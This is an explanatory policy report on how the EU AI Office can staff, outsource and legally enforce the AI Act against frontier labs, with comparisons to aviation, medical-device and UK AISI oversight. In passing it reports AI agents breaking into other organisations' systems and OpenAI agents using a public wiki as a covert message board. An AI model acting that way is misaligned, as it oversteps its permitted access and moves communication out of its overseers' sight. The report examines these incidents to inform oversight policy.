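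Besides taking advice from panel members, the Commission can appoint them as independent experts for an evaluation under Article 92. For example, it could ask a cyber specialist on the panel to help attack a simulated network, and the specialist's findings could become evidence in a case.

People from abroad can also join the panel more easily than the Office. At least four-fifths of the panel's members must come from the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway, which leaves room for 12 others. The European Commission lists 11 such members, including the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The chair is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an Irish researcher. On 9 October 2026 the panel held a special meeting about recent loss-of-control incidents, whether people can still monitor new models, and AI systems that improve themselves. A safety unit of about 40 people could hardly cover that range of subjects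 with its own staff.

### What part-time experts cannot do

Panel members have other jobs, mostly in universities. If each gives the Office two days a month, together they would provide 1,440 days a year, about as much as seven full-time employees. But under the rules, a typical task would go to three members, who would provide only 72 days a year. A full inspection in five risk areas takes about 300 working days on the earlier assumptions, so it would take them more than four years.

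The Commission pays members only for leading or contributing to tasks that the Office has requested, so alerts they prepare on their own initiative seem to be unpaid, apart from travel expenses. Some will do this work anyway, but a system for spotting dangerous models shouldn't rely on volunteers having spare time.

Setting up the panel also took time. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, the Commission adopted the panel's rules in March 2025, and applications closed on 14 September. The Commission then took more than eight months to appoint the members. It presumably spent part of that time checking candidates' interests and balancing genders and nationalities, since each country may have at most three members and should have at least one if it has a suitable candidate.

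The European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) bars anyone who currently works for, or has a contract with, a company that provides AI systems or models. Applicants must declare jobs, consultancy and research funding from the previous five years, including support for their research organisation, but these do not automatically disqualify them. A rule against past ties would have excluded many of the people who have seen how a frontier lab works.

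The panel and the contractors also overlap. Adam Gleave, who co-founded FAR.AI, and Markus Anderljung of GovAI are both on the panel. The published list of 5 November 2026 still included Alessandro Abate, the Office's lead scientific adviser. The Commission has to consider conflicts of interest when it assigns tasks, so it can keep members away from work in which they have a stake. It would still be hard to find a reviewer in this field with no connection to the people whose tests they are reviewing.

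### Few testers, many of them close to the labs

The same few organisations have contracts with several governments. SecureBio won a contract from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US CAISI), the US Commerce Department's model-testing body, before the EU award. SaferAI won a British public contract worth GBP 63,543 in October 2025. The entry on Find a Tender, the UK's official procurement site, lists one bid and gives "absence of competition for technical reasons" as the justification. This is weak evidence of scarcity, because buyers can use that justification to award a contract without looking for rivals. The supply of qualified contractors probably also varies by subject. Technopolis could assemble a large team for sociotechnical risks, but far fewer organisations know how to test whether a model helps someone make a pathogen.

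Many of these testers also work with the companies the Office supervises. FAR.AI has helped developers improve their safeguards, and its *From Discovery to Deployment* mentions red-teaming of OpenAI's GPT-5. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists SecureBio and Nemesys Insights as grantees. The Forum is an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and AI companies helped pay for the fund.

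None of this shows that the organisations did biased work. Testing models for companies is one of the main ways to learn how to test them, and a grant may have paid for methods that the Commission can now use. But a tester who relies on labs for income, or for early access to their models, has a reason not to upset them. Knowledge of the Commission's private tests could also reach a company through people who work for both.

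A company could also accuse a contractor of hostility. A lab facing a large fine would surely point out that SaferAI, which now helps build the tests for one of the main risks under the AI Act, campaigned for active enforcement of the Act.

The law makes the problem worse for formal evaluations. According to the European Commission, experts it appoints under Article 92 must meet the same conditions as panel members, including independence from any AI provider. On a strict reading, this would exclude an organisation that has a contract to test models for a lab. The Commission could have such organisations build tests and its own staff run them in formal cases. Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) shows that the detailed rules on choosing the experts were still a draft in April 2026, a year after the Commission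 had announced the tender. The Commission has since adopted them.

Unlike a private client, the Commission can order a company to give its evaluators access, so an expert working under Article 92 does not need to stay on good terms with the lab to see the model.

The Office could also borrow expertise from another government, though this works better for some tasks than for others. *Looking ahead* (2025), a study of possible cooperation between the Office and UK AISI, recommends that the two communicate regularly about monitoring risks and reporting incidents, but work separately where confidentiality requires it. Companies give UK AISI proprietary information, and they might well share less if they thought all of it would reach the Office, a regulator that can fine them.

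### What the Office has to do itself

Someone at the Office has to specify what contractors should do. If the contract covers only whether a model can answer virology questions, the contractor may deliver an excellent test of that, but the Office will still know little about whether the model helps in a laboratory. The threshold for concern matters even more, because it could determine whether a company has to change its product. Contractors can propose a threshold, but the Commission is responsible for it.

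Checking a contractor's work also takes technical skill. Officials need to rerun some tasks, read some transcripts and judge whether the contractor tried hard enough to bring out the model's abilities. Competent testers can also disagree. Irregular and UK AISI reached different conclusions about whether GPT-6 Astra could break into well-defended networks, and an official with no experience of such tests would have little basis for choosing between them.

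A contractor can help explain a disputed result, but the Commission has to defend its own decision. It will struggle to do so if the one person who understands the test has moved to an AI company by the time of the hearing.

By a rough calculation, contracting out inspections would cut the number of specialists the Office needs by about half, but it would still have to recruit. This assumes that outsiders carry out 20 full inspections a year, which take 1,200 person-weeks, and that the Office spends one day checking every five days of their work. Checking would then take 240 person-weeks, or six full-time people. If the Office also had two people in each of five risk areas to specify the work and keep up with the research, it would need 16 specialists, compared with 30 if it did everything itself.

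The Office seems to have the beginnings of such a team in its safety unit, and it has help from the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's science service. In February 2026 the two bodies co-authored a paper on how evaluations can give useful information about risks without overburdening companies, according to the JRC's *New paper in Science* (2026). People who can write that paper can probably judge a contractor's test, but there may be too few of them to judge five contractors at once.

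### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Aviation shows what can happen when a regulator delegates work and no longer follows it closely. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets aircraft makers' employees do part of its certification work. Boeing's unit for this work had about 1,500 members, and an FAA office of fewer than 50 people oversaw them. The unit's members acted for the FAA, but Boeing still paid them.

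Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases a flight-control function called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from one sensor. Boeing had made MCAS more powerful during development. The US transportation department's inspector general reported in 2020 that the FAA's flight-test staff knew of this change, but that key certification engineers said they did not.

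In 2019 an international team of aviation authorities concluded that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's proposed checks were adequate. In September 2020 the US House transportation committee described an internal Boeing survey from 2016. Among respondents who acted for the FAA, 39% reported possible undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Congress then passed a law that requires the FAA to approve the people who act on its behalf and forbids companies to interfere with their work.

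The comparison with AI is strongest on knowledge. A lab's engineers know far more about its model than any official does. Adding a new scaffold or web search can also make a model more capable after its first assessment, much as Boeing's redesign made MCAS more powerful. The inspector general's finding also suggests that if a contractor tells the AI Safety unit about a model's new ability, the compliance staff handling the case need to hear about it too.

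The comparison with the FAA is weaker on who does the work, because FAR.AI and Technopolis are not employed by the companies they help to inspect, so the pressure on them is less direct. The AI Act's basic rule that providers evaluate their own models is a closer parallel. This rule goes further than the FAA did in one way, because a lab can release a model without any approval, whereas Boeing needed a certificate before it could sell the aircraft. The FAA also had decades of accident data and detailed standards to work with. Without these, the AI Office could read everything a lab sends and still not know which test would reveal the danger.

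### PIP and the notified bodies

In the EU, makers of many medical devices must have a private inspection company, known as a notified body, check their products or quality systems before sale. The manufacturer chooses and pays the notified body. The AI Act uses notified bodies for some high-risk AI systems, though not for general-purpose models.

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold breast implants filled with cheap industrial silicone in place of the approved gel. About 300,000 women worldwide received PIP implants. The notified body was TÜV Rheinland, a large German inspection company. According to the EU's Court of Justice, TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. It never examined the implants themselves or PIP's business records, which could have shown that the company was buying the wrong silicone. French government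 inspectors discovered the fraud in March 2010, after reports of unusually frequent ruptures.

Lord Howe, then a British health minister, reviewed the UK authorities' response in 2012. He found that PIP had committed deliberate fraud and recommended that the regulator gather evidence about devices from a wider range of sources. The Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that notified bodies had no general duty under the old law to make surprise visits or test devices, though they had to act on signs of a problem. The EU's newer medical device law requires surprise audits at least once every five years.

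A regulator that relies on documents and pre-arranged tests of AI models could make the same mistake. A company might, through fraud or a mix-up, give inspectors a version with stronger safeguards than its customers get. This is easier to check for a model than for an implant, because the Office can open an ordinary customer account from Brussels, run some of the same tests without warning and compare the results.

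But PIP broke a clear rule, and a laboratory could have proved it by analysing the gel, whereas no laboratory test can settle whether a model might escape human control. Surprise inspections would therefore catch a company that misdescribes its model, but would not help much with a danger that nobody yet knows how to measure.

### Should AI companies hire their own auditors?

Some researchers and legislators want accredited private auditors to examine AI developers, as accountants examine company finances. Auditing firms can pay market salaries, hire from any country and grow without waiting for the EU budget. The developers would pay for the audits, and several governments could use the same report. This arrangement is attractive to a regulator that needs up to two and a half years to get one new inspector working.

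The EU already has a mild form of outside evaluation. Under the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), companies that sign the safety chapter agree to have independent outsiders evaluate their models, in addition to running their own tests. A company is exempt if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it searches for a qualified evaluator and fails to find one. The second exemption is sensible while evaluators are scarce, but it gives companies little reason to help the market for them grow. The European Commission has been working with experts on what qualifications and independence evaluators should have.

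California considered going further. Senate Bill 813, introduced in 2025, would have licensed private bodies to certify AI developers and given certified developers some protection in lawsuits, but it did not pass that year. In September 2025 the state adopted SB 53, which requires large developers to disclose how they use outside evaluators. Legislators had removed a requirement for annual independent audits starting in 2030. In January 2026 Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher who now sits on the Scientific Panel, launched AVERI, a non-profit that promotes audits of frontier labs. He and his colleagues proposed four levels of assurance. At the higher levels, auditors get deeper access and rely less on what the developer tells them.

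The main objection to outside auditors is that they may be lenient with the companies that choose and pay them. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat provides good evidence that this happens and that better rules can reduce it. Industrial plants there normally hired their own pollution auditors. For a random group of plants, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan instead assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants cut their emissions.

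The AI Office could copy much of this design by choosing the auditors itself and charging companies for the audits. Its tender already follows half of the design, since the Commission selects and pays the contractors. Random assignment would be harder because it works when there are many interchangeable auditors. Testing a model for cyber or biological risks is far less standardized than measuring smoke from a chimney.

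Guaranteed demand for private audits would probably attract new firms over several years, but higher standards can shrink the supply in the short run. When the EU's stricter medical-device law took effect in May 2021, only about 20 notified bodies had qualified under it, compared with more than 50 under the old rules, and the EU later had to give manufacturers more time. To accredit AI auditors, a public body would have to write the standard, examine the applicants and recheck some of their work. In the EU, that body would most likely be the AI Office, which would need the same scarce specialists to do it.

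## From a test result to a decision that survives in court

If the AI Office shows that a model can break into a well-defended company network, it has not yet proved that the provider broke the law. The AI Act requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks but does not ban dangerous models as such, so the Commission also has to show what the provider knew, what it did about the danger and why that was not enough. To impose a fine, the Commission must also show intent or negligence. A provider can also break the rules with a harmless model, for example by sending the Office misleading documents.

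The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how such a case works. The Commission was still drafting these rules in December 2025 (Bertuzzi, *Enforcement of AI models' rules in preparation by EU Commission*, 2025). They entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, eight days after the Office's powers began. The gap probably did little harm, because the Office begins a case by asking questions.

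### Questions and dialogue

The Office needs a reason to start asking questions, which may come from an incident report, a news story or one of the European Commission's reporting channels. Engineers and lawyers should then write the request for information together, since a company can answer a vague question truthfully without revealing anything useful. They also need a record of what they asked, when the reply came and who has handled it since.

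Under the procedural rules, a document that cannot be opened or contains malware counts as not received. This could cause problems in a hacking case, where the most important evidence may be code that the model wrote to attack someone.

Before requesting access to a model or demanding changes, the Office can also invite the company to a structured dialogue about its tests and safeguards, as Christoph explains. Engineers have to lead the questioning, but a lawyer should keep the minutes, because the company may later dispute what it said.

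All of this can happen before the Commission opens formal proceedings, and the Commission can even evaluate the model before then, so the date a case opens is a poor guide to when the investigation began.

### Turning a test into evidence

If the Commission wants access to a model, its decision must specify the technical means, the conditions and the deadline. The rules let it ask for the model's weights, the servers that host it and every level of access the provider's own employees have. Mentioning weights removes some of the doubt left by the Act's wording. The Commission can also set a minimum speed, so that a company can't obstruct a test by slowing the model down.

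The Commission may require the company to switch off any logging that would record the tests. This keeps the tests private, but it can leave the Office with the only complete record. Its engineers then have to save the exact model version, the settings, the instructions and the transcripts of every run, including the failures. If they report only the three runs in which a model broke into a network, the company's lawyers will ask how many other runs there were.

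Lawyers also have work to do before the first test. When the Commission appoints outside experts, it has to consider their contracts with any model provider over at least the previous 12 months. The company whose model is being tested can object to an expert it considers unqualified or biased. It is better to settle such objections before testing, because the results could otherwise be lost.

### The company's right to reply

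Before fining a provider, the Commission has to send it preliminary findings that set out the suspected breach and the evidence. Someone has to connect a technical result, such as a success rate on a simulated network, to a specific duty in the Act. An engineer could easily overlook a missing legal step, and a lawyer could claim more than the test showed.

The company gets at least 21 days to respond in writing and can ask for more time. Its reply may be up to 50 pages of no more than 4,700 characters each, or about 39,000 words, not counting annexes that contain only evidence. The people who ran the tests will probably have to help answer the reply, which takes them away from other inspections.

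The company can also see the Commission's file after it receives the preliminary findings. It gets every document mentioned in the findings, with business secrets blacked out. A small number of outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can usually see the rest of the file without redactions, but they must not show it to the company. The Commission does not disclose its internal documents or those of the Scientific Panel unless it needs to do so to prove its case.

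This creates a problem for private tests. The Office has to keep the test questions secret, but a company can't easily contest a score without knowing what the model had to do. The rules forbid the outside experts from using what they see for any other purpose. Even so, the Office should probably assume that a test it uses in a case may leak, and keep equivalent tasks in reserve.

Handling confidential documents also takes up staff time. If the file contains documents from several labs, officials may have to go through them one by one and weigh each lab's secrets against the accused company's right to defend itself.

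### Commitments, orders and fines

A company can end a case early by offering commitments that the Commission makes binding. The Office needs engineers who can tell whether a commitment is specific enough to check. A promise to run dangerous tests without internet access, and to let inspectors verify this, would be much better than "We will improve containment", which would be nearly useless. The Commission can reopen a closed case if the company breaks its commitments or gave misleading information, or if the model's systemic risks change significantly.

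If there is no agreement, the Commission can demand changes to the model or impose a fine. Under Article 101, the Commission must take a company's commitments into account when setting a fine, including commitments made under the Code of Practice.

The procedural rules also let the Commission act much faster in urgent cases. It can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. It needs only a prima facie finding of a breach (evidence that looks sufficient at first sight) and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects.

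A company would almost certainly challenge such an order. In its *Consultation Response to AI Office Consultation on Detailed Arrangements* (2026), the technology industry association CCIA Europe argued that the Act gives the Commission interim powers over AI systems but not over models, and that an implementing regulation cannot add powers the Act lacks. It also objected that the draft gave companies no right to be heard before an order.

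The final rules still allow a temporary ban and provide no specific hearing for it. The objection that such a ban falls outside the rules' scope is serious, because the Act required the Commission to set detailed arrangements for evaluations and fines, and a temporary ban is neither. The Commission could answer that Article 93 already lets it restrict or withdraw a model, and that the general right to be heard under EU law applies even where the rules do not repeat it. Until a court decides, the Office cannot be sure that the ban, its fastest tool, is legally valid.

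### What a court would check

A company can challenge the Commission's decision before the EU's General Court and then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. The judges check whether the evidence is accurate, reliable, consistent and complete enough to support the conclusion, but they do not rerun technical tests.

In 2009 the Commission fined the chipmaker Intel EUR 1.06 billion over rebates to computer makers. It had used an economic test to judge whether an equally efficient rival could have matched those rebates. The General Court found errors and gaps in that analysis and annulled the fine in January 2022, and the Court of Justice upheld the judgment in October 2024. The Commission lost despite decades of experience with competition cases, and tests of AI models are far newer than that kind of economic analysis.

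Going to court does not automatically suspend a decision, but a company can ask for a suspension, as Amazon did under the DSA. In September 2023 the General Court's president suspended Amazon's duty to publish an archive of advertisements, and the Court of Justice lifted the suspension six months later. A similar suspension under the AI Act could let a company keep selling a model for months after the Commission had judged it dangerous.

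### The first requests, August to December 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on Monday 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler. Some accounts give 29 August, which is too late, because Borak and Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* both reported the requests on 26 August. In the Euractiv article, Henna Virkkunen said the Commission had used its new powers that week.

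There were really two sets of requests. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright. Virkkunen told Euractiv that these were developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions. Some developers of the most advanced models received questions about safety and security:

- how they protect a model from theft, by people or by an AI
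- how much access they give to outside evaluators
- what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders
- how they monitor the use of a model after release

The Commission did not name the recipients of its August requests. Virkkunen said it had left out some providers because it was already in close dialogue with them. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, likewise reported that the requests went mainly to companies without such informal contact. So they may have missed OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies whose models had just broken into other organisations' systems.

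The documents were titled "Simple request for information". According to Euractiv, if a company ignores one, the Commission can send a second request, and the company risks a fine for not replying only after that. This is a gentle start, but an uncooperative company could use it to gain time.

The Commission's tone hardened in September. OpenAI confirmed on 5 September that its agents had used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board, and two days later the Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report. On 11 September its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. He would not say when OpenAI's report had arrived, although the Act requires companies to report serious incidents without undue delay.

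OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported these requests by 9 October, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) did so on 14 October. The Commission was asking both companies for additional details in November, according to Uuk.

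Formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could open in December 2026 or January 2027, according to Bloomberg's sources cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

Such a case would be legally difficult. The Act exempts research, and lawyers doubt that it covers incidents during tests. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission might instead treat them as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The break-in at Hugging Face also came before the Commission's powers began, and EU law does not allow retroactive penalties, so the Commission would probably have to show that the company's failings continued after 2 August.

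### How long a case takes under the DSA

The Commission has enforced the DSA against very large online platforms since August 2023, and its case against X is the best guide to how long an AI case might take. It prepared by opening a technical centre in Seville in April 2023, four months before the platforms' duties began. By early 2025 it had about 130 people on DSA enforcement and planned to have about 200, whereas the AI Office's two enforcement units started with 72.

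The table compares X's case with a possible AI case that opens in January 2027 and moves at the same speed. Dates for the AI case from January 2027 on are projections, as is the date of the judgment on X, which assumes that the General Court takes 26 months. The court took 26 months to reject the retailer Zalando's challenge to its classification as a very large platform, and 28 months to reject a similar challenge by Amazon.

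| Step | X under the DSA | Months after duties began | AI case | Months after powers began |
|---|---|---:|---|---:|
| Duties or powers begin | August 2023 | 0 | 2 August 2026 | 0 |
| First request for information | 12 October 2023 | 2 | 24 August 2026 | 1 |
| Formal case opens | 18 December 2023 | 4 | January 2027 | 5 |
| Preliminary findings | 12 July 2024 | 11 | August 2027 | 12 |
| Fine | 5 December 2025 | 27 | End of 2028 | 29 |
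| Company goes to court | February 2026 | 30 | March 2029 | 31 |
| Judgment | April 2028 | 56 | May 2031 | 57 |

The AI Office has so far roughly kept pace with the DSA team, despite its smaller staff. In the DSA case against X, the slowest step before X went to court came later. It took 17 months to get from the preliminary findings to the fine of EUR 120 million.

American pressure probably explains part of that wait. US trade negotiators called the DSA a "non-tariff barrier", according to *Enforcement spotlight* (2025), an analysis by the Brussels think tank CFG. The EU replied that its digital rules were not up for negotiation. But in July 2025 the Financial Times reported that the Commission had delayed its decision on X during the trade talks. After the fine, the US government barred Thierry Breton, the former commissioner behind the DSA, from entering the country.

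But Donald Trump did not return to office until January 2025, six months after the preliminary findings, so his administration cannot have caused the whole delay. A new Commission had also taken over in December 2024, and X had the right to study the file and defend itself. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much each factor contributed.

The Commission also began with the easier part of the case. It fined X for misleading blue check marks, a poor archive of advertisements and barriers to researchers who wanted data. Investigators could see much of this by using the website. When it issued the fine, the Commission had not yet decided the harder question of whether X did enough about illegal content and disinformation.

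The AI Office may well follow the same pattern. Its first fine will probably be for something like a missing summary of training data or a late incident report, because these are much easier to prove than an inadequate assessment of loss of control.

### Cases that outlast the model

AI companies replace models faster than the Commission completes cases. X's case took almost 24 months from its opening to the fine, longer than three of these four well-known models were available:

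| Model and service | Released | Withdrawn | Months available |
|---|---|---|---:|
| GPT-4 in ChatGPT | March 2023 | April 2025 | 25 |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT | May 2024 | February 2026 | 21 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet in Anthropic's API | June 2024 | October 2025 | 16 |
| GPT-4.5 in OpenAI's API | February 2025 | July 2025 | 5 |

A model stays at the frontier for even less time. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by 10 September 2026, according to Cornelißen. OpenAI had released a stronger successor by late November.

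The European Commission can still fine a company after it withdraws a model, though ordering the company to make that model safer would achieve nothing. Under the Commission's rules, it can impose the fine up to five years after the breach, or after a continuing breach ends. Each request for information restarts the five years, up to a limit of ten, and the period is paused while a court reviews the Commission's decision.

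A decision about an old model can also set the standard for new ones. If the Commission finds that a lab's containment was too weak in 2026, the lab will struggle to defend the same methods for its next model. That next model may even legally count as the same model if it comes from the same pre-training run. If a company has published a model's weights, copies will remain in use long after the company stops offering the model.

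However, the evidence may disappear, because the procedural rules do not explicitly require anyone to keep a retired model available for testing. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, but this is voluntary. The Office should therefore run its most important tests early, even if the legal argument takes years.

### Changes before any fine

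A case can also change a company's behaviour long before it ends. In April 2024 the Commission opened a DSA case over TikTok Lite, an app that rewarded people for watching videos. TikTok suspended the rewards two days later. The Commission closed the case without a fine 105 days after opening it, when it made TikTok's promise to withdraw the rewards from the EU binding.

TikTok also changed its practices in Romania after the annulled 2024 presidential election led to another investigation. CFG reports that the company labelled political content better and added 120 experts on manipulation. Christoph argues that other platforms took the DSA more seriously once they saw the Commission open cases.

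The effect on the wider problem is less clear. CFG also describes a NATO-affiliated centre's study of Facebook posts from Polish and Lithuanian accounts in 2023 and 2024. The study found no overall fall in harmful content after the DSA took effect. A company under investigation may fix the feature in question and leave the rest of its business largely unchanged.

AI companies may have started to respond as well. Before the Office's powers began, Anthropic turned down a meeting with MEPs and ENISA about its Mythos model, reportedly because of short notice. The Commission replied that it would secure access from August if needed, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. By June Anthropic had offered ENISA access, as Pisonero Hernández reported, and by September the agency was testing the newer Mythos 5. The prospect of enforcement may have helped, though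 OpenAI's earlier offer of access to its model also put pressure on Anthropic.

A lab loses little by allowing a test, and TikTok could give up its rewards program without much damage to its main app. A lab that had to withdraw its best model would lose far more, so it would have a much stronger reason to fight the Commission in court.

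## How other governments built model-testing bodies

The British government began testing frontier models in November 2023, seven months after it first announced funding for this. It needed no new law because the companies gave it access voluntarily. The AI Office can demand access, but it had still not announced an evaluation 34 months after its founding. The United States started with far less money for testing than Britain, yet in June 2026 its government forced a company to withdraw two models.

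### Britain's taskforce and institute

In April 2023, five months after the launch of ChatGPT, Rishi Sunak's government announced GBP 100 million for a taskforce on the technology behind it. In June it appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, as chair. Hogarth wrote that September that the responsible department had only one full-time frontier AI researcher when he arrived. The British government therefore started with almost no expertise of its own, much as the Commission did a few months later.

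Sunak turned the taskforce into a permanent body, the AI Safety Institute, in November 2023, when he hosted a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The institute published its first results in May 2024, on five models it did not name. The next government renamed it the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in February 2025.

UK AISI had more than 30 technical researchers by then. According to Transformer, it had about 90 in August 2025, among some 250 staff, so it gained about four technical people a month. The AI Office grew at a similar rate in its best period, but only if you count all its staff, not just technical staff.

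Growth may have slowed since. In October 2026 the British AI minister still put the number of technical experts at "over a hundred" (Narayan, 2026, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*). That could mean 105 people or 150. If the figure is close to 105, even a body with UK AISI's advantages finds it hard to keep adding specialists.

The AI Security Institute says it has a budget of GBP 66 million a year and priority access to public computing facilities worth more than GBP 1.5 billion. The budget comes to at most GBP 660,000 per technical expert, but most of this is not salary, since it also pays for other staff, research grants and equipment.

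In October 2026 the UK government announced another GBP 120 million for UK AISI and GBP 100 million for a new laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The GBP 120 million is nearly two years of the institute's current budget, but the annual increase depends on how many years the money has to cover.

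### Why UK AISI could hire quickly

Unlike the AI Office, UK AISI can recruit people of nearly all nationalities for many technical roles, and it pays better. Pay was probably not the deciding factor in its recruitment, though. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the institute attracted top technical people even though private companies pay more.

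The government also freed UK AISI from much of the usual procedure. Hogarth told Transformer that this let it act like "great startups within government". British civil-service rules already allow departments to hire some specialists temporarily without a full open competition. Speed helps because a candidate with several offers is much more likely to accept one that arrives within weeks.

Hogarth also had GBP 100 million before he had a team, so he could offer jobs that were already funded, which the Commission could not do for its latest AI Office posts. The prime minister personally supported him, which presumably made other departments more willing to make exceptions to their rules.

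Of UK AISI's advantages, its task would be the hardest for a regulator to copy. Its researchers don't have to write secondary legislation, answer complaints or prepare evidence for a court. They can choose a risk they know how to test and leave another until next year. Risto Uuk told Transformer that many of them may work entirely on advanced models, outside any regulatory environment. By contrast, some of the AI Office's first specialists must have spent much of their time preparing rules.

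These advantages arrived together, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. A research task alone does not seem to be enough, because the American institute also had one but, with less money and weaker political support, stayed much smaller.

### What happens when a lab says no

UK AISI has no legal power to demand access to a model. At Bletchley Park, leading companies agreed to let governments test their models before release, but Politico reported in April 2024 that several of them had not yet given the institute that access. The institute had researchers and tests before it had this access.

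Cooperation improved, and by 2026 UK AISI was regularly testing models before their release. But in September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the institute. Anthropic's announcement said the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model.

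On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until the US government had tested them. Asked to justify the policy, an American official began, "Because they're American companies". The official also said the aim was to secure US systems before sharing the models with partners.

The White House reversed its position on Britain's testing of AI models after 17 days. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) cites an 11 October Telegraph report that American developers could again give Britain early access. The next day, the British government said UK AISI was evaluating the latest models after work with developers and the US government, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).

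The seventeen-day pause was more than four times as long as UK AISI's whole test of GPT-6.2 Astra, which took four days. During a pause of that length, a company could develop a model, release it and sell it to thousands of businesses, and the institute's results would arrive too late to influence the release. The US government had made a request that the two companies had more reason to respect, though neither had a quarrel with UK AISI.

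A legal right of access would not necessarily have solved this. If the United States forbids a company to share a model abroad and another country demands access, the company has to break one of the two rules, and an American company would probably obey the US government. The AI Office is less exposed to this problem because it mostly inspects models already on the European market, which will not include any that the US government keeps from being shared abroad.

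### The directors' letter

UK AISI's influence comes from what it tells ministers. On 29 November 2026 its directors wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, and the institute published the letter the next day (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*).

Burnham read two passages aloud to a committee of MPs on 30 November (transcript in Byrne 2026, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*). In the first, the directors say that AI companies now use AI to build their next models and that there is evidence this is speeding up development. They don't know how far it will go, or whether AI could eventually build better AI without human involvement. In the second, they say they believe AI could outpace people's ability to oversee and control it if things continue as they are, but they "remain highly uncertain".

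The institute also warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody has reliable proof that they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

The letter is careful, and its central claim is a forecast that no test of a current model could confirm. The government still acted on it at once. Burnham announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and set out four principles for an international agreement: human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and AI for good purposes. UK AISI will publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Burnham also offered UK AISI's expertise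 to other countries and to AI companies.

Few regulators could change a government's agenda that quickly. UK AISI is part of a ministry, has been talking to the labs for three years, and had just spent months testing their newest models, so ministers had good reason to listen. But none of Burnham's announcements required companies to do anything.

### The British debate about powers

Whether UK AISI should remain a research body became an urgent question in October 2026. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, asked whether the institute was still fit for purpose and described it as treading a delicate path between access to the labs and louder calls for regulation.

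MPs said in November that the British institute's voluntary arrangements were not enough. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) praises the institute's work but says cooperation cannot guarantee access to models before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when the government and a company disagree about safety. The ten gaps it identifies in the British framework include the lack of any statutory power to require access or incident reports, or to restrict or halt a release.

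The committee's third point is probably the most important. A company loses little by letting UK AISI test a model if it can ignore the result. The institute has not yet found a serious danger in a model that the company wanted to release anyway, which would be the hardest test of cooperation.

The British government has moved towards some powers over AI companies, but only in one area. On 19 October it tabled an amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, a proposed law on protecting essential services. Smith (2026), a critic of the amendment, says in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that it would let the government inspect AI companies, require them to test their models and penalise those that refuse. The amendment could apply to a developer anywhere in the world if, for example, a British energy company relied on its model.

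Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes a narrower purpose, to understand how AI-related cyber incidents happen and stop them from recurring. The bill may allow more than the government intends to do. Much depends on later regulations, which ministers want to discuss with industry first. Parliament had not yet passed the bill at the end of November.

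On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a general law that would require independent tests of frontier models. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports his argument that a British law would have limited effect because companies build these models mainly in the United States and China, and that it could make Britain lose access to them.

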